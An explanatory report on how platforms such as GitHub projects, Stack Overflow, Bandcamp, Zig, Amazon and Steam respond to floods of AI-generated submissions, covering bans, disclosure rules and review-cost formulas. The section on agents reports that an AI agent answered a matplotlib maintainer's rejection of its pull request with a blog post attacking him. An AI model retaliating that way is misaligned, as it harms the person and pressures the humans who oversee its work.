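# How online platforms have adapted to floods of machine-generated submissions

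## How open submission works, and how to measure a flood

Open submission means taking work from strangers and having someone check it. Fiction magazines rely on it, as do self-publishing stores, music services, open-source software hosts, question-and-answer sites and servers where scientists post papers before formal publication. It brings in work that no editor would have thought to commission and gives unknown people a way to contribute. It also depends on the attention of reviewers, usually a small group, many of them volunteers.

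Since late 2022, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have let people produce and send submissions with almost no effort, but checking each one still takes a person's time. Platforms have responded with bans, disclosure rules, detection software, limits on volume, submission closures, smaller rewards and faster review.

A submission is work that an outsider sends to a platform, such as a story, book, song, answer, paper, code change or bug report. The platform may accept, reject or remove it. A machine-generated submission is one whose content came wholly or mostly from an AI system, whoever sent it. Slop is machine-generated work of little value that someone sent without care. Plenty of machine-generated work is not slop, and a rule aimed at one can easily affect the other. A reviewer is anyone who checks submissions, paid or unpaid, including editors, moderators,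 maintainers and security engineers.

### Who sends, who checks and who pays

| Platform | Who sends | Who checks, and when | Who pays for the checking | Cost of a bad item that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction magazine | Writers who want a fee and a credit | Editors and first readers, before publication | The magazine | A wasted fee and some of the readers' trust |
| Marketplace for books or music | Self-publishers and musicians who earn per sale or per play | Software at upload, staff mostly after complaints | The operator, out of its commission | Buyers' money, and sales that other sellers lose |
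| Code host | Programmers, from professionals to students | The project's maintainers, before the change goes in | The maintainers, in unpaid hours, or their employers | A fault in every program that relies on the code |
| Question-and-answer site | Anyone with an account | Other users by voting, and volunteer moderators, after posting | The volunteers | A wrong answer that readers copy |
| Preprint server | Researchers | Volunteer moderators, before posting | The volunteers, with a small paid staff | A flawed paper in the permanent record |

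On GitHub, the largest code host, anyone can copy a public project, change the copy and submit the change as a pull request. A maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, must review the request before merging it. Reports of security flaws often come instead through bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting real flaws. Volunteers maintain some widely used projects. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, who put its downloads at about 130 million a month.

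Preprint servers check submissions much less than readers tend to assume. Moderators at arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, check whether a paper is on topic and meets ordinary scholarly standards, but they do not referee it. Once arXiv announces a paper, it stays in the record, and bad entries there can harm people who never submitted anything. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points to documented cases of generated articles that carried real researchers' names.

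When a platform reviews submissions before publishing them, a flood delays everyone, including honest senders. Most marketplaces and question-and-answer sites review after publication, so the public sees the junk before reviewers remove it.

### What the effort of writing used to do

Few of these platforms used to need a limit on how much one person could submit, because a short story takes days to write and a paper takes months. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that before AI there was an easily discernible practical limit to independent output, and arXiv's moderators stepped in only when somebody went well above it. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, similarly argued that journals could rely on volunteer referees because submission rates were "bounded by human writing speed".

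Reviewers could also take the effort behind a submission as a sign of commitment. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that as a maintainer of Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, he felt he owed a proper review to anyone who had learned the project, its programming language and its procedures well enough to open a pull request. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this an implicit social contract, in which contributors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give scarce attention in return.

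GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* recalls the era of mailing lists, when a newcomer had to subscribe, learn the culture, format a patch correctly and argue for it. These steps filtered for engagement but also shut many people out, so projects and platforms spent years deliberately lowering this barrier, with pull requests and with tasks labelled as good first issues. Generative AI then removed what remained of it.

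The result is a gap between the cost of making and the cost of checking. Ankur Sethi, in *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping*, set a few minutes to produce a short story with a language model against the hours a person needs to read and evaluate it. For code the making can take seconds. Saying no is costly as well: one practitioner in the material that Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, collected complained that rejecting such changes takes longer than writing the code would have. (The title borrows from the denial-of-service attack, in which someone knocks out a server by burying it in traffic.)

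The benefits and the work also fall to different people, since the sender gets the credit and the maintainer has to look after the code for years. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026), written by a maintainer, describes merged changes as a kind of currency because recruiters look at GitHub profiles. After three pull requests of raw AI output addressed the same DataFusion problem in one day, Saucer (2026) wrote in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, "I could have dropped that issue into an agent just as easily." If he is right, such a submission is worth no more than the judgement its sender added. If the sender added none, the reviewer gets a draft he could have generated just as easily himself, and must also find out whether anyone read it.

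GitHub, Lamb and Saucer all say that most senders are trying to help, or at least mean no harm. Maintainers were already sorting through noise from automated code scanners long before ChatGPT.

The best measurement of what this did to ordinary projects shows a smaller effect than the word "flood" suggests. Afroz and colleagues took 294 popular repositories (a repository is a project's store of code and discussion), fitted a statistical model to their weekly activity in 2023 and 2024, and compared its projection for 2025 with what happened. Pull requests ran 6.8 percent above the projection, roughly 27,000 extra over the year. The share that maintainers merged fell about 1 percent overall, but 18 percent among people who sent a project exactly one. Those one-time senders accounted for only about 25 of the 520 or so extra pull requests per week. The rest came from people who sent a project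 two or more, a group that would include a student using a coding agent as well as long-standing contributors.

The design's obvious weakness is that it attributes to AI whatever changed in 2025, even if maintainers had simply become stricter with strangers. When the researchers moved the start date back to 2024, the same test produced spurious effects for bug reports and other issues, so the pull-request results are the ones to trust. The data stop in December 2025, before the agents of 2026 had much effect.

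### From pasted text to agents

In February 2023, people using chatbots overwhelmed the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld with submissions. Its editor said in Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* that they were mostly outsiders following "side hustle" advice about easy money. Each sender had to prompt a chatbot, copy the text and submit it through a form. That took minutes, which still limited how many stories one person could send.

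An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it read web pages, run programs and use online accounts. Neil described how a person can ask an agent for a list of interesting projects, then for problems in them, then for pull requests to fix those problems, without ever having used the software. Lamb saw one account open 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts had sent work to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had sent over 500 pull requests in all.

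Agents can also reply to maintainers' questions. In 2022, a maintainer who doubted a pasted chatbot answer could ask its sender a question and learn a good deal if no reply came. Lamb now gets replies that are plainly unedited agent output, so maintainers can no longer screen submitters as easily by asking a question, and a thoughtful review may teach nobody anything. In February 2026, an agent opened a pull request at matplotlib, which requires a human who can demonstrate understanding of any new code. When Shambaugh closed it, the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him, which Willison (2026) took as a sign of how autonomously it was running.

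The submissions have also changed. Early generated stories and answers were often obviously bad. In late 2026, Lamb complained about "correct" changes that miss the real problem, deal with one that no user has, or treat a symptom and leave its cause in place. Reviewers need to know the whole system to see these flaws, so submissions that look better take longer to reject.

The main episodes, in order:

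- December 2022: Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, bars ChatGPT answers within days of the chatbot's release.
- February 2023: Clarkesworld stops taking stories.
- September 2023: Amazon, amid complaints about generated books, limits self-publishers to three new titles a day.
- Mid-2025: maintainers start flagging slop pull requests in rising numbers, by the count in Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*.
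- October 2025: arXiv's computer science section begins to demand proof of peer review for survey articles and position papers, as Singh (2025) recorded.
- January 2026: curl, a widely used tool for moving data across the internet, ends its bug bounty.
- February 2026: the matplotlib agent answers a rejection with a blog post.
- May 2026: the slop pull requests in Vanderose's sample reach their peak.
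- September 2026: agents write the first draft of more than 40 percent of GitHub's new pull requests, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), and arXiv has a record month.
- October 2026: DataFusion's pile of open pull requests reaches 500, from about 300 in the summer.

The peak in May is hard to reconcile with the autumn entries. Agents may have improved, but maintainers may also have tired of labelling slop or stopped accepting pull requests. Baltes (2026) warned in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that projects that disable pull requests disappear from any sample of newly opened ones. A falling count of slop is therefore good news only if projects still accept pull requests.

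### What to count before acting

An operator who feels overwhelmed should know five numbers before choosing a remedy. Most platforms can get them from a few weeks of logs and a stopwatch.

Submissions per week are easy to count, but it helps to count first-time submitters separately. Lamb found that the number of accounts sending their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October 2026, while the number of open pull requests grew by about two thirds. Duplicates are also worth counting separately, because three answers to one problem take three checks and give at most one useful result.

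Valid share is the fraction of submissions that turn out to be worth having, such as confirmed bugs or publishable stories. Acceptance rates are the usual substitute, but they are unreliable when reviewers are tired, because a reviewer who has stopped reading carefully may start accepting more or fewer submissions. A better method is to have an experienced person judge a small random sample each month as if there were no queue. Ordinary logs are not enough, since in Vanderose's data maintainers closed or labelled most of the slop pull requests without giving a reason.

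Minutes per check should cover all the work a submission causes, including rejections, correspondence and second looks. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code in 278,790 review conversations. At arXiv, the September intake also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Machine time should be counted too. DataFusion runs automated tests on each change, and on some days in the autumn those tests waited more than seven hours to start.

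Submissions per account shows whether a flood comes from many people or a few. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed open-source AI projects on GitHub and measured how often a human other than the author formally reviewed a change. The rate stayed at about 80 percent for pull requests without traces of AI. It was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor. For accounts that submit in bulk, with or without signs of AI, the rate fell below 30 percent. Much of the apparent gap between human and AI work therefore came from differences between ordinary and very prolific contributors.

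The machine-generated share of submissions is the hardest figure to get. Rules that require submitters to say whether and how they used AI give an undercount. In Vanderose's sample of slop, senders had disclosed AI use in 14 percent of cases. Software that estimates AI use from the text has errors of its own. DSHR's Blog (2026) reported that, by one such estimate, most papers sent to the journal *Organization Science* by February 2026 involved AI in the writing, and that submissions had risen 42 percent since ChatGPT appeared.

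It is also the least useful of the five for choosing a remedy. The 239 code reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. They cared whether the change was small, explained and tested, and whether someone would take responsibility for it afterwards. Rahman and colleagues call missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to make up for what is missing.

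### Two formulas

The first formula gives the growth of the backlog in a week:

backlog growth = submissions × minutes per check − reviewer minutes available

The second gives the price of each useful result:

reviewer time per good item = minutes per check ÷ valid share

Suppose a software project receives 100 submissions a week, a quarter of them good. Each check takes 30 minutes on average, and the reviewers together have 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, a week. Checking every submission takes 100 × 30 = 3,000 minutes, so the backlog does not grow, and reviewers spend 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120 minutes for each good submission. The table shows what happens when the volume or the share of good submissions changes.

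| Situation | Submissions per week | Valid share | Backlog growth per week | Reviewer time per good item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 25% | 0 | 2 hours |
| Twice the volume, same mix | 200 | 25% | 50 hours | 2 hours |
| Same volume, worse mix | 100 | 5% | 0 | 10 hours |
| The usual good work plus a flood of junk | 500 | 5% | 200 hours | 10 hours |

When volume doubles and the mix of good and bad work stays the same, each hour of reviewing still finds as much good work, but there are too few hours. More reviewers or quicker checks would fix that. At 15 minutes each, 200 submissions would fit into the 50 hours available. A volume cap, which limits how many submissions one account can make or have open in a given period, would also restore the balance, but it would turn away good work along with the rest unless senders held back their weakest pieces first.

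When the valid share of submissions falls but volume does not, the backlog stays at zero and the queue looks healthy. But reviewers now spend ten hours for each good item they find, and they find five a week instead of 25. Hiring more reviewers would not help, because no submissions are waiting to be read. Platforms have to act before review, by giving people less reason to send junk, asking for evidence up front, or restricting who may submit.

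The last row is closest to what platforms describe, with the same 25 good items among 475 bad ones. A cap that halved both good and bad submissions would still leave the backlog growing by 75 hours a week, and reviewers would still spend ten hours for each good item. A filter that caught 380 of the bad items and none of the good ones would leave 120 submissions. The backlog would grow by 10 hours a week, and reviewers would spend 2 hours 24 minutes for each good item. If the filter also rejected five of the good items, the backlog would grow by only 7.5 hours. Because losing good work can make the backlog look better, a platform should not be managed by its backlog alone.

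The 30 minutes is an average over good and bad submissions, which can take different amounts of time to check. Once most of the queue is bad, the time needed to confidently reject a bad submission matters more than anything else in the process. For example, if a good submission takes 60 minutes to check and a bad one takes 20, the average is 30 minutes when 25 percent of submissions are valid. When only 5 percent are valid, the average drops to 22 minutes, but reviewers spend 22 ÷ 0.05 = 440 minutes for each good submission they find. Halving the time it takes to reject a bad one lowers that to 250 minutes. If rejections take twice as long because the junk has become more plausible, it rises to 820.

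The formulas also treat reviewer hours as fixed, but volunteers can leave. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, assumes that reviewers decide how much time to offer by weighing what an hour of reviewing is likely to contribute against what else they could do with it. On that assumption, a reviewer who gets one good item in ten hours will leave sooner than one who gets five. If a fifth of the 50 hours were lost, backlog growth in the third row of the table would rise from zero to 10 hours a week.

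### Judging a response

Resilience is a platform's ability to keep accepting good work from strangers when submissions multiply, without losing quality or openness. Afroz and colleagues drew on a theory of organisational resilience, which describes how institutions absorb a shock, adapt to it and learn from it. They worried that the defensive measures used to absorb a shock, which take little effort and protect reviewers at once, can over time cut off the supply of newcomers who would become reviewers. Five outcomes together show whether a platform has avoided this problem.

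Backlog is the obvious measure of a flood. It is best expressed as waiting time, since a queue of 500 submissions means little without knowing how fast the platform clears it.

Quality is the standard of accepted submissions, and it can fall while the backlog shrinks. Lamb has noticed maintainers approving changes seemingly on a coding agent's assessment alone. Corrections and retractions will reveal a drop in quality slowly, so occasionally reviewing accepted work a second time is a better way to measure it.

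"Newcomers kept" is the share of first-time senders who get something accepted or who come back. Newcomers matter more than their output suggests. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors were 49 percent of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made under 2 percent of the changes. They also cite a survey of people whose pull requests had failed, in which about 30 percent said the experience had put them off.

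Wrongful rejections include every good submission that a platform turns away. Some are false positives, meaning human work wrongly judged to be machine-generated. Others are good papers over the submission limit and good stories sent while submissions were closed, and these never reach an appeals process. Some maintainers in Vanderose's study said they rejected a change only because it looked like AI to them. Nobody can know how often such hunches are wrong unless someone else rereads a sample of the rejections.

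The last outcome is reviewers leaving. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who reported that several groups under the Python umbrella were taking the year off because of burnout, and Lamb wrote that falling behind had him "questioning the future of open source software engineering". *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) calls the effect on volunteers' motivation dire. Departures are easy to count, but hours worked per reviewer usually fall first, and an operator who tracks reviewer minutes for the backlog formula already has that figure.

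## Banning machine-generated submissions

Operators who have measured a flood often try a ban first, because announcing one takes an afternoon and needs no new software. But bans are less common than the attention they get suggests. Hora (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies on AI contributions. Only 14.9 percent of the policies, about 42, forbid AI-written code, while 83.3 percent permit or encourage it.

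### What a ban has to specify

A platform that bans AI submissions still has to decide how much AI use is too much. Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to listeners, bars music that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part". Musicians also use AI to clean up a recording or suggest a chord progression, as Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) pointed out, so Bandcamp has to decide when help becomes substantial. The maintainers of Zig, a programming language, avoided that judgement by setting the limit at zero. Zig's *Code of Conduct* bars generated code and prose, paraphrases of generated text, and any use of a language model for translation or spelling correction.

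A ban on any AI use is easy to understand but almost impossible to check, since nobody reading a bug report can tell whether its author used a chatbot to fix the punctuation. Bandcamp worded its ban to cover what a listener might notice, which leaves room for arguments about how much AI use is too much.

A ban also has to specify where it applies. Zig's rule covers its code repositories and two official chat spaces, and anyone may start a separate Zig community with other rules. Some projects ban certain senders instead of machine-generated text. Hora found that refusing fully autonomous agents was one of the most common measures against slop. A project that does this can still accept work from people who used an AI assistant.

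Platforms differ in who enforces their bans, what evidence they require and what penalties they impose. Bandcamp's staff may remove music on suspicion alone, according to Engadget's *Bandcamp prohibits music made ‘wholly or in substantial part’ by AI*, and listeners can report tracks. Code projects more often close the pull request and block the account. Wikipedia's editors wrote special deletion rules for generated pages. Since 2024, the developers of NetBSD, a free operating system, have presumed that generated code is legally "tainted", and nobody may add any without written approval from the project's core team.

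### Stack Overflow's "temporary" ban

Stack Overflow's moderators announced their ban on 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow temporarily suspend responses from OpenAI’s ChatGPT chatbot* (2022) reported the next day that their main reason was that ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers was too low. People had posted wrong answers since the site opened, but ChatGPT's wrong answers looked right, and anyone could produce dozens of them in an hour.

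The site relies on readers to vote good answers up and bad ones down, but a reader who does not already know the subject can mistake a fluent wrong answer for a good one. Python programmers raised the same problem when discussing a similar rule for their own forum in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*. One also warned that people and bots could use such answers to collect reputation points, which give an account more privileges, and then use the account for spam.

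The moderators turned out to be right about the error rate. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 517 of the site's questions and found inaccuracies in 52 percent of its answers.

The company that runs Stack Overflow also hosts many smaller question-and-answer sites, together called Stack Exchange. Each site decided for itself whether to ban machine-generated posts, and 18 had done so by April 2023, according to Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. Moderators enforced the bans by reading posts and running detection software, then removed what they judged to be generated and suspended some of the accounts. In 2023, moderators went on strike over how far they could act on their own judgement.

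On Meta Stack Overflow, the forum where users discuss the site itself, the moderators later widened the rule from ChatGPT to all generative AI, including its use to reword a human-written answer. The ban was described as temporary, but DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that it was still in force when the company began testing its own AI answers on three smaller sites. On those sites, a generated draft stays hidden until a user with some standing has checked and edited it.

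By then the site's help page listed different reasons: users expect answers written by people, AI cannot reliably cite sources, and anyone who wanted a chatbot's answer could have asked a chatbot. The last reason has held up much better than the one from 2022. The case for a ban based on errors weakens as models improve and make fewer of them, but a chatbot's answer only becomes easier to get elsewhere.

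The company also ran a small experiment in which it showed some users a banner reminding them that the site does not allow AI-generated answers. Stack Exchange (2024) reported that the group with the banner had fewer posts flagged as AI-generated and no significant change in answer rates. The company then offered the banner to every site in its network. The drop in flags could mean that users pasted fewer AI-generated answers or that they disguised them better. Still, the banner is easy to show and reaches people who did not know the rule.

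### The study of the ban

The most detailed evidence on the effects of the Stack Overflow ban comes from Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, in *Unraveling the Impact* (*Information Systems Research*). They compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a section of Reddit where people also ask programming questions. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change on Stack Overflow after the ban and subtracts the change over the same period on AskProgramming, which had no ban. If the two sites would otherwise have moved in parallel, the remainder is the effect of the ban.

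Answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone relative to those on AskProgramming, and they received more upvotes. The wording of questions did not discernibly change. Users also posted fewer questions and answers. The table lists these findings alongside estimates from additional tests in the study's online appendix. These estimates give an idea of the size of the effects but are not the study's main results.

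| Outcome on Stack Overflow after the ban | Finding | Estimates from additional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Longer | +0.37 |
| Answer complexity | Higher | +0.24 |
| Votes per answer | More | +0.81 in one test, +0.40 in another |
| Answers per user per week | Fewer | −0.08 in a sample of 12 million observations, −1.20 in one of 143,463 |
| Questions per user per week | Fewer | −0.007 in the large sample, no significant change in the small one |
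| First-time contributors | Fewer | None |

An effect of −0.08 means about eight fewer answers a week for every hundred users. The smaller sample gives an estimate about fifteen times as large, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The effect on answer length, 0.37, is even harder to interpret because the appendix gives no unit. The ban lengthened the average answer by less than one word if the figure is measured in words, or by more than 40 percent if it is a logarithm. The decline in first-time contributors comes from a supplementary analysis, and the researchers describe it cautiously.

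*Unraveling the Impact* found that the fall in answers was steeper among users with higher reputation. The moderators were trying to protect these users from bad answers, but the users did not respond by answering more, which is a reason to doubt that a ban will please experts.

#### The check using Italy

The main weakness of the comparison is that the ban came five days after ChatGPT's release. Almost all of the study's "before" period predates ChatGPT, and its "after" period includes both ChatGPT and the ban. The comparison isolates the effect of the ban only if ChatGPT alone would have affected the two sites equally.

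Stack Overflow's ban probably did not make its answers longer. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, studied Stack Overflow and Reddit's developer communities from October 2021 to March 2023 and found that ChatGPT affected activity only on Stack Overflow. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) found that ChatGPT had made the site's questions harder and both questions and answers longer, as people took their easy problems elsewhere. Answers could therefore have grown longer because of ChatGPT, even without the ban.

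Borwankar and colleagues addressed this problem with a second natural experiment. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in Italy for about a month in the spring of 2023, so users there lost access to it while Stack Overflow's rules stayed the same. Contributors reacted much as they had to Stack Overflow's ban. This is good evidence against the idea that harder questions explain the reaction, because taking ChatGPT away should, if anything, have sent some easy questions back to the site.

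Italy's ban cut off access to ChatGPT itself, which no platform can do. Stack Overflow users could still use ChatGPT even though the site banned posting its answers.

#### The 440-person experiment

The researchers also wanted to know whether people write differently under a ban, because Stack Overflow could have looked better by comparison if AI answers had simply made AskProgramming worse. They recruited 440 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to imagine answering a question on a forum that had just banned generative AI. Half were told that AI was still available on other platforms, as it was for Stack Overflow's users. The other half read a version modelled on the situation in Italy.

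Participants rated how the rule would change their answer on a scale from −2 (extremely decrease) to 2 (extremely increase). Effort averaged 0.62, friendliness 0.38 and depth of knowledge 0.11. All three were statistically distinguishable from zero, though the change in depth of knowledge was tiny, about an eighth of a standard deviation. People in the Italian version expected to put in somewhat more effort (0.71) than those in the Stack Overflow version (0.53). The other two ratings did not differ between the groups.

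In their written comments, 36 percent described spending more time on careful answers, and 19 percent insisted that their expertise did not depend on tools. The researchers call this compensatory knowledge signalling, in which people respond to a site setting human work apart by trying harder to show that their own work deserves the distinction.

The experiment measures people's predictions of their own behavior. Each participant compared the two policies directly, which makes the expected answer easy to guess. Few people also tell a researcher that they would put less effort into helping a stranger. The experiment supports the idea that a ban can raise effort but gives little guidance on how much.

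None of the three parts measures what worried the moderators. Votes record what readers thought of an answer, and the moderators' complaint was that readers liked wrong answers. To test whether the ban addressed their concerns, someone would have to have experts check a sample of answers from before and after it for errors, and count the hours moderators spent. The fall in posts is also hard to interpret, because a ban that works removes answers. If the counts leave out deleted posts, as the site's public database does, some of the decline comes from moderators deleting posts.

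### The missing visitors

Anyone looking at Stack Overflow today sees a site that banned AI and then lost almost all its questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the monthly counts:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, ChatGPT's release | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

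The site had already lost nearly half its questions before ChatGPT, and many former users blame moderators who closed questions as duplicates and were curt with beginners. Chatbots, which answer in seconds and never close a question, are the obvious cause of the collapse after 2022, not the ban. The ban applied only to posts on the site, so it could not stop people from taking their questions elsewhere.

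The count therefore cannot show whether the ban helped. Stack Overflow imposed the ban only five days after ChatGPT's release, which is far too short a period for a baseline. Any estimate of the ban's effect has to use another site as the baseline, and the result depends on which site is chosen.

Ma and colleagues matched Stack Exchange sites that had banned machine-generated submissions with similar sites that had not. The sites share the same software and much of the same culture. After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13 percent on average. The share of questions that received an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3 percent, and the number of answers per question stayed the same. Both changes were significant only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

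Their explanation is that a ban makes a site more distinct from a chatbot, and that difference attracts people when chatbots are unreliable on the topic or when they want to talk to a person. Where chatbots answer well and people don't much care about talking to a person, the ban mostly deprives answerers of a useful tool.

The Reddit comparison shows that the ban reduced posts on Stack Overflow, while the comparison inside the network shows no effect on technical sites like it. The second seems more convincing on post volume, because Reddit's programming communities did not lose users as Stack Overflow did. However, sites in the network chose whether to ban, and those whose moderators organised a ban within four months may already have been more active. Matching on observable characteristics removes only part of that difference.

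The exodus has also changed the ban's purpose. The site now gets about 32 questions a day, few enough for a small group of experts to check every answer, but many experts have left. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

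In December 2025, the company itself launched a chatbot, AI Assist, which draws first on answers that the community has verified. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community replies that people who predict the site's death confuse a change in how people get knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge. That may be right about the archive, but the ban cannot restore the flow of new questions.

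### Bandcamp, Zig and the reasons for other bans

Bandcamp announced its ban in January 2026. The company called music "much more than a product to be consumed" and, as MusicRadar (2026) quoted it, wanted to put "human creativity first". It also has a commercial reason to do so, because its customers come to support musicians. Bandcamp's argument was about the purpose of music and did not claim that generated tracks sound bad, so better generators would not weaken it. They would make the rule harder to apply, because staff and listeners must identify the tracks by ear or from clues on the seller's page.

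Open-source projects ban AI contributions for several reasons. Among the projects that *You can contribute if you* (2026) classed as prohibiting AI, some cite the burden on maintainers, 16 cite uncertainty over the copyright of generated code, and eight object on ethical grounds, such as harm to society and the environment. A model may reproduce code whose owner never agreed to the project's licence, in which case the project would have no right to distribute it. Bans based on quality or copyright could end if the tools improve or the courts settle the copyright question, but those based on ethics probably would not.

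In April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned any contribution made with the help of AI language tools because of concerns about copyright, ethics and quality. It left room to reconsider if someone could show a tool that raised none of these concerns.

Machine-generated submissions from a project's own members can also prompt calls for a ban. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a 19,000-line change to Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs. A member of the project's technical committee had produced it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and more than 80 developers signed a petition for a project-wide ban.

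Zig's ban has more to do with developing contributors than with the quality of their code. The explanation Tsai quotes in *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy* is that when a successful project receives more pull requests than it can process, the efficient response would be to stop accepting imperfect ones. A project that keeps reviewing them is putting effort into newcomers, who may learn from the review and return with better work. When a language model writes the reply to a careful review, that effort is lost, however good the code is.

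Researchers have measured the effects of bans almost entirely on question-and-answer sites, which make their posts public. Bandcamp and Zig have stated the aims of their bans and received much praise from supporters, but neither the aims nor the praise shows whether fewer generated submissions arrived.

### The arguments for and against

The best argument for a ban is that it spares reviewers from judging quality. A maintainer who wants to refuse a plausible generated patch can close it with a link to the rule, instead of having to find what is wrong with it and explain it, perhaps more than once.

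In the earlier example, reviewers received 500 submissions a week, of which 25 were good. With an hour to check a good one and 20 minutes for a bad one, they spent 440 minutes for each good submission. If a ban lets them recognise 300 of the bad ones as machine-generated and reject each in two minutes, the time falls to 224 minutes. If they can recognise only 100, it falls to 368. A ban therefore saves less time as generated work gets harder to recognise, which has been the trend since 2022.

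The main objection to a ban is that platforms must judge who wrote a submission instead of whether it is good, which can be harder. Honest people comply, while the careless submitters who caused the flood still paste in machine-generated text and deny it.

Supporters can reply that a rule is useful even if it doesn't catch everyone, because it tells senders what the site wants and most of them mean well. Stack Exchange's banner experiment fits this view. The reply is weaker where the penalty is severe and the evidence is a hunch, because the rule then harms people who did nothing wrong. If reviewers in the example above also mistook five of the 25 good submissions for generated ones, the reviewing time per remaining good item would rise from 224 minutes to about 266, and five people would have reason not to return. Zig's rule against machine translation could similarly shut out people who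 write poor English, though the project lets them post in their own language and leaves readers to translate.

The other objection is that a ban turns away good work. Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, is written in Zig and belongs to Anthropic, and its developers rely heavily on AI. They keep their own modified copy of Zig, and Willison (2026) reported that their changes had made Bun compile four times as fast. Zig's rule excludes such an improvement if a language model helped write it, however good it is and however well its contributors understand it. Ma and colleagues found that a smaller share of questions got an accepted answer on time, which may be a milder version of the same loss.

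Zig's defenders would say that the project is short of reviewers, not code, and that anyone who wants Bun's changes can get them from Bun's copy. Giving up some useful code to save reviewers' time is reasonable for a volunteer project with a long queue. A ban suits a marketplace or a question-and-answer site less well, because the loss there falls on buyers or askers who never agreed to it. Zig's approach also depends on the improvement being available elsewhere, and few outside contributors have the team needed to keep a separate copy of a programming language in step with the original.

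The objection is weaker against a ban based on copyright, because good code can infringe as easily as bad code. But such a ban may not reduce the risk of infringement. If reviewers cannot recognise generated code, some gets in even though contributors promised not to submit any. Their promise may help show that the project acted in good faith, but the project still contains the code.

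## Allowing AI use on condition that it is disclosed

A platform that cannot recognise generated work, or wants to keep the good part of it, can accept the work and ask senders how they made it. Most of the policies that Hora counted permit AI in some form, but their conditions vary a lot. Amazon's self-publishing service collects the answers for its own use, while the game store Steam shows them to buyers. The Linux and LLVM software projects care less about the tool than about whether the sender understands the code and will take responsibility for it.

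### Telling the platform: Amazon

Since September 2023, anyone who publishes or republishes a book through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing has had to report AI-generated text, images (including cover art) and translations. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* define content as "AI-generated" if a tool produced the actual text or picture, even if the author edited it heavily afterwards. If the author created the content and used a tool only to brainstorm, edit, refine or check it, the content is "AI-assisted" and the author does not have to report it.

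Under Amazon's KDP rule, a novelist who spends six months rewriting an AI-generated draft must still declare it. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon issues new AI guidelines for its KDP platform* noted this consequence when the rule appeared. A novelist who has a chatbot polish every sentence of her own weak draft doesn't have to declare anything. An honest author can easily apply this definition because she knows where the draft came from, but a reviewer who sees only the finished book can hardly apply it.

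Publishers must disclose AI use to Amazon, but the guidelines do not provide for telling buyers, although a translated book must credit its translator. Amazon checks books with software and human reviewers and may ask for more information before a book goes on sale. It may also reject or remove a book, and the publisher can then appeal. The guidelines set no separate penalty for a false disclosure. Amazon also introduced a daily limit on new titles in the same month as the disclosure requirement, as Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles* reported.

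### Telling buyers: Steam

In January 2024, Valve, which owns Steam, added AI questions to its release form. Video Games Chronicle's *Steam pages will now disclose which games use AI-generated content* described the plan to put the answers on store pages. Valve's *Content Survey* separates content that developers made with AI tools beforehand from content that AI generates during play, such as improvised dialogue. For content generated during play, developers must also describe the guardrails that keep the system from producing illegal material. Valve's staff compare the answers with the game before release, and afterwards developers can change them only through Steam's support staff.

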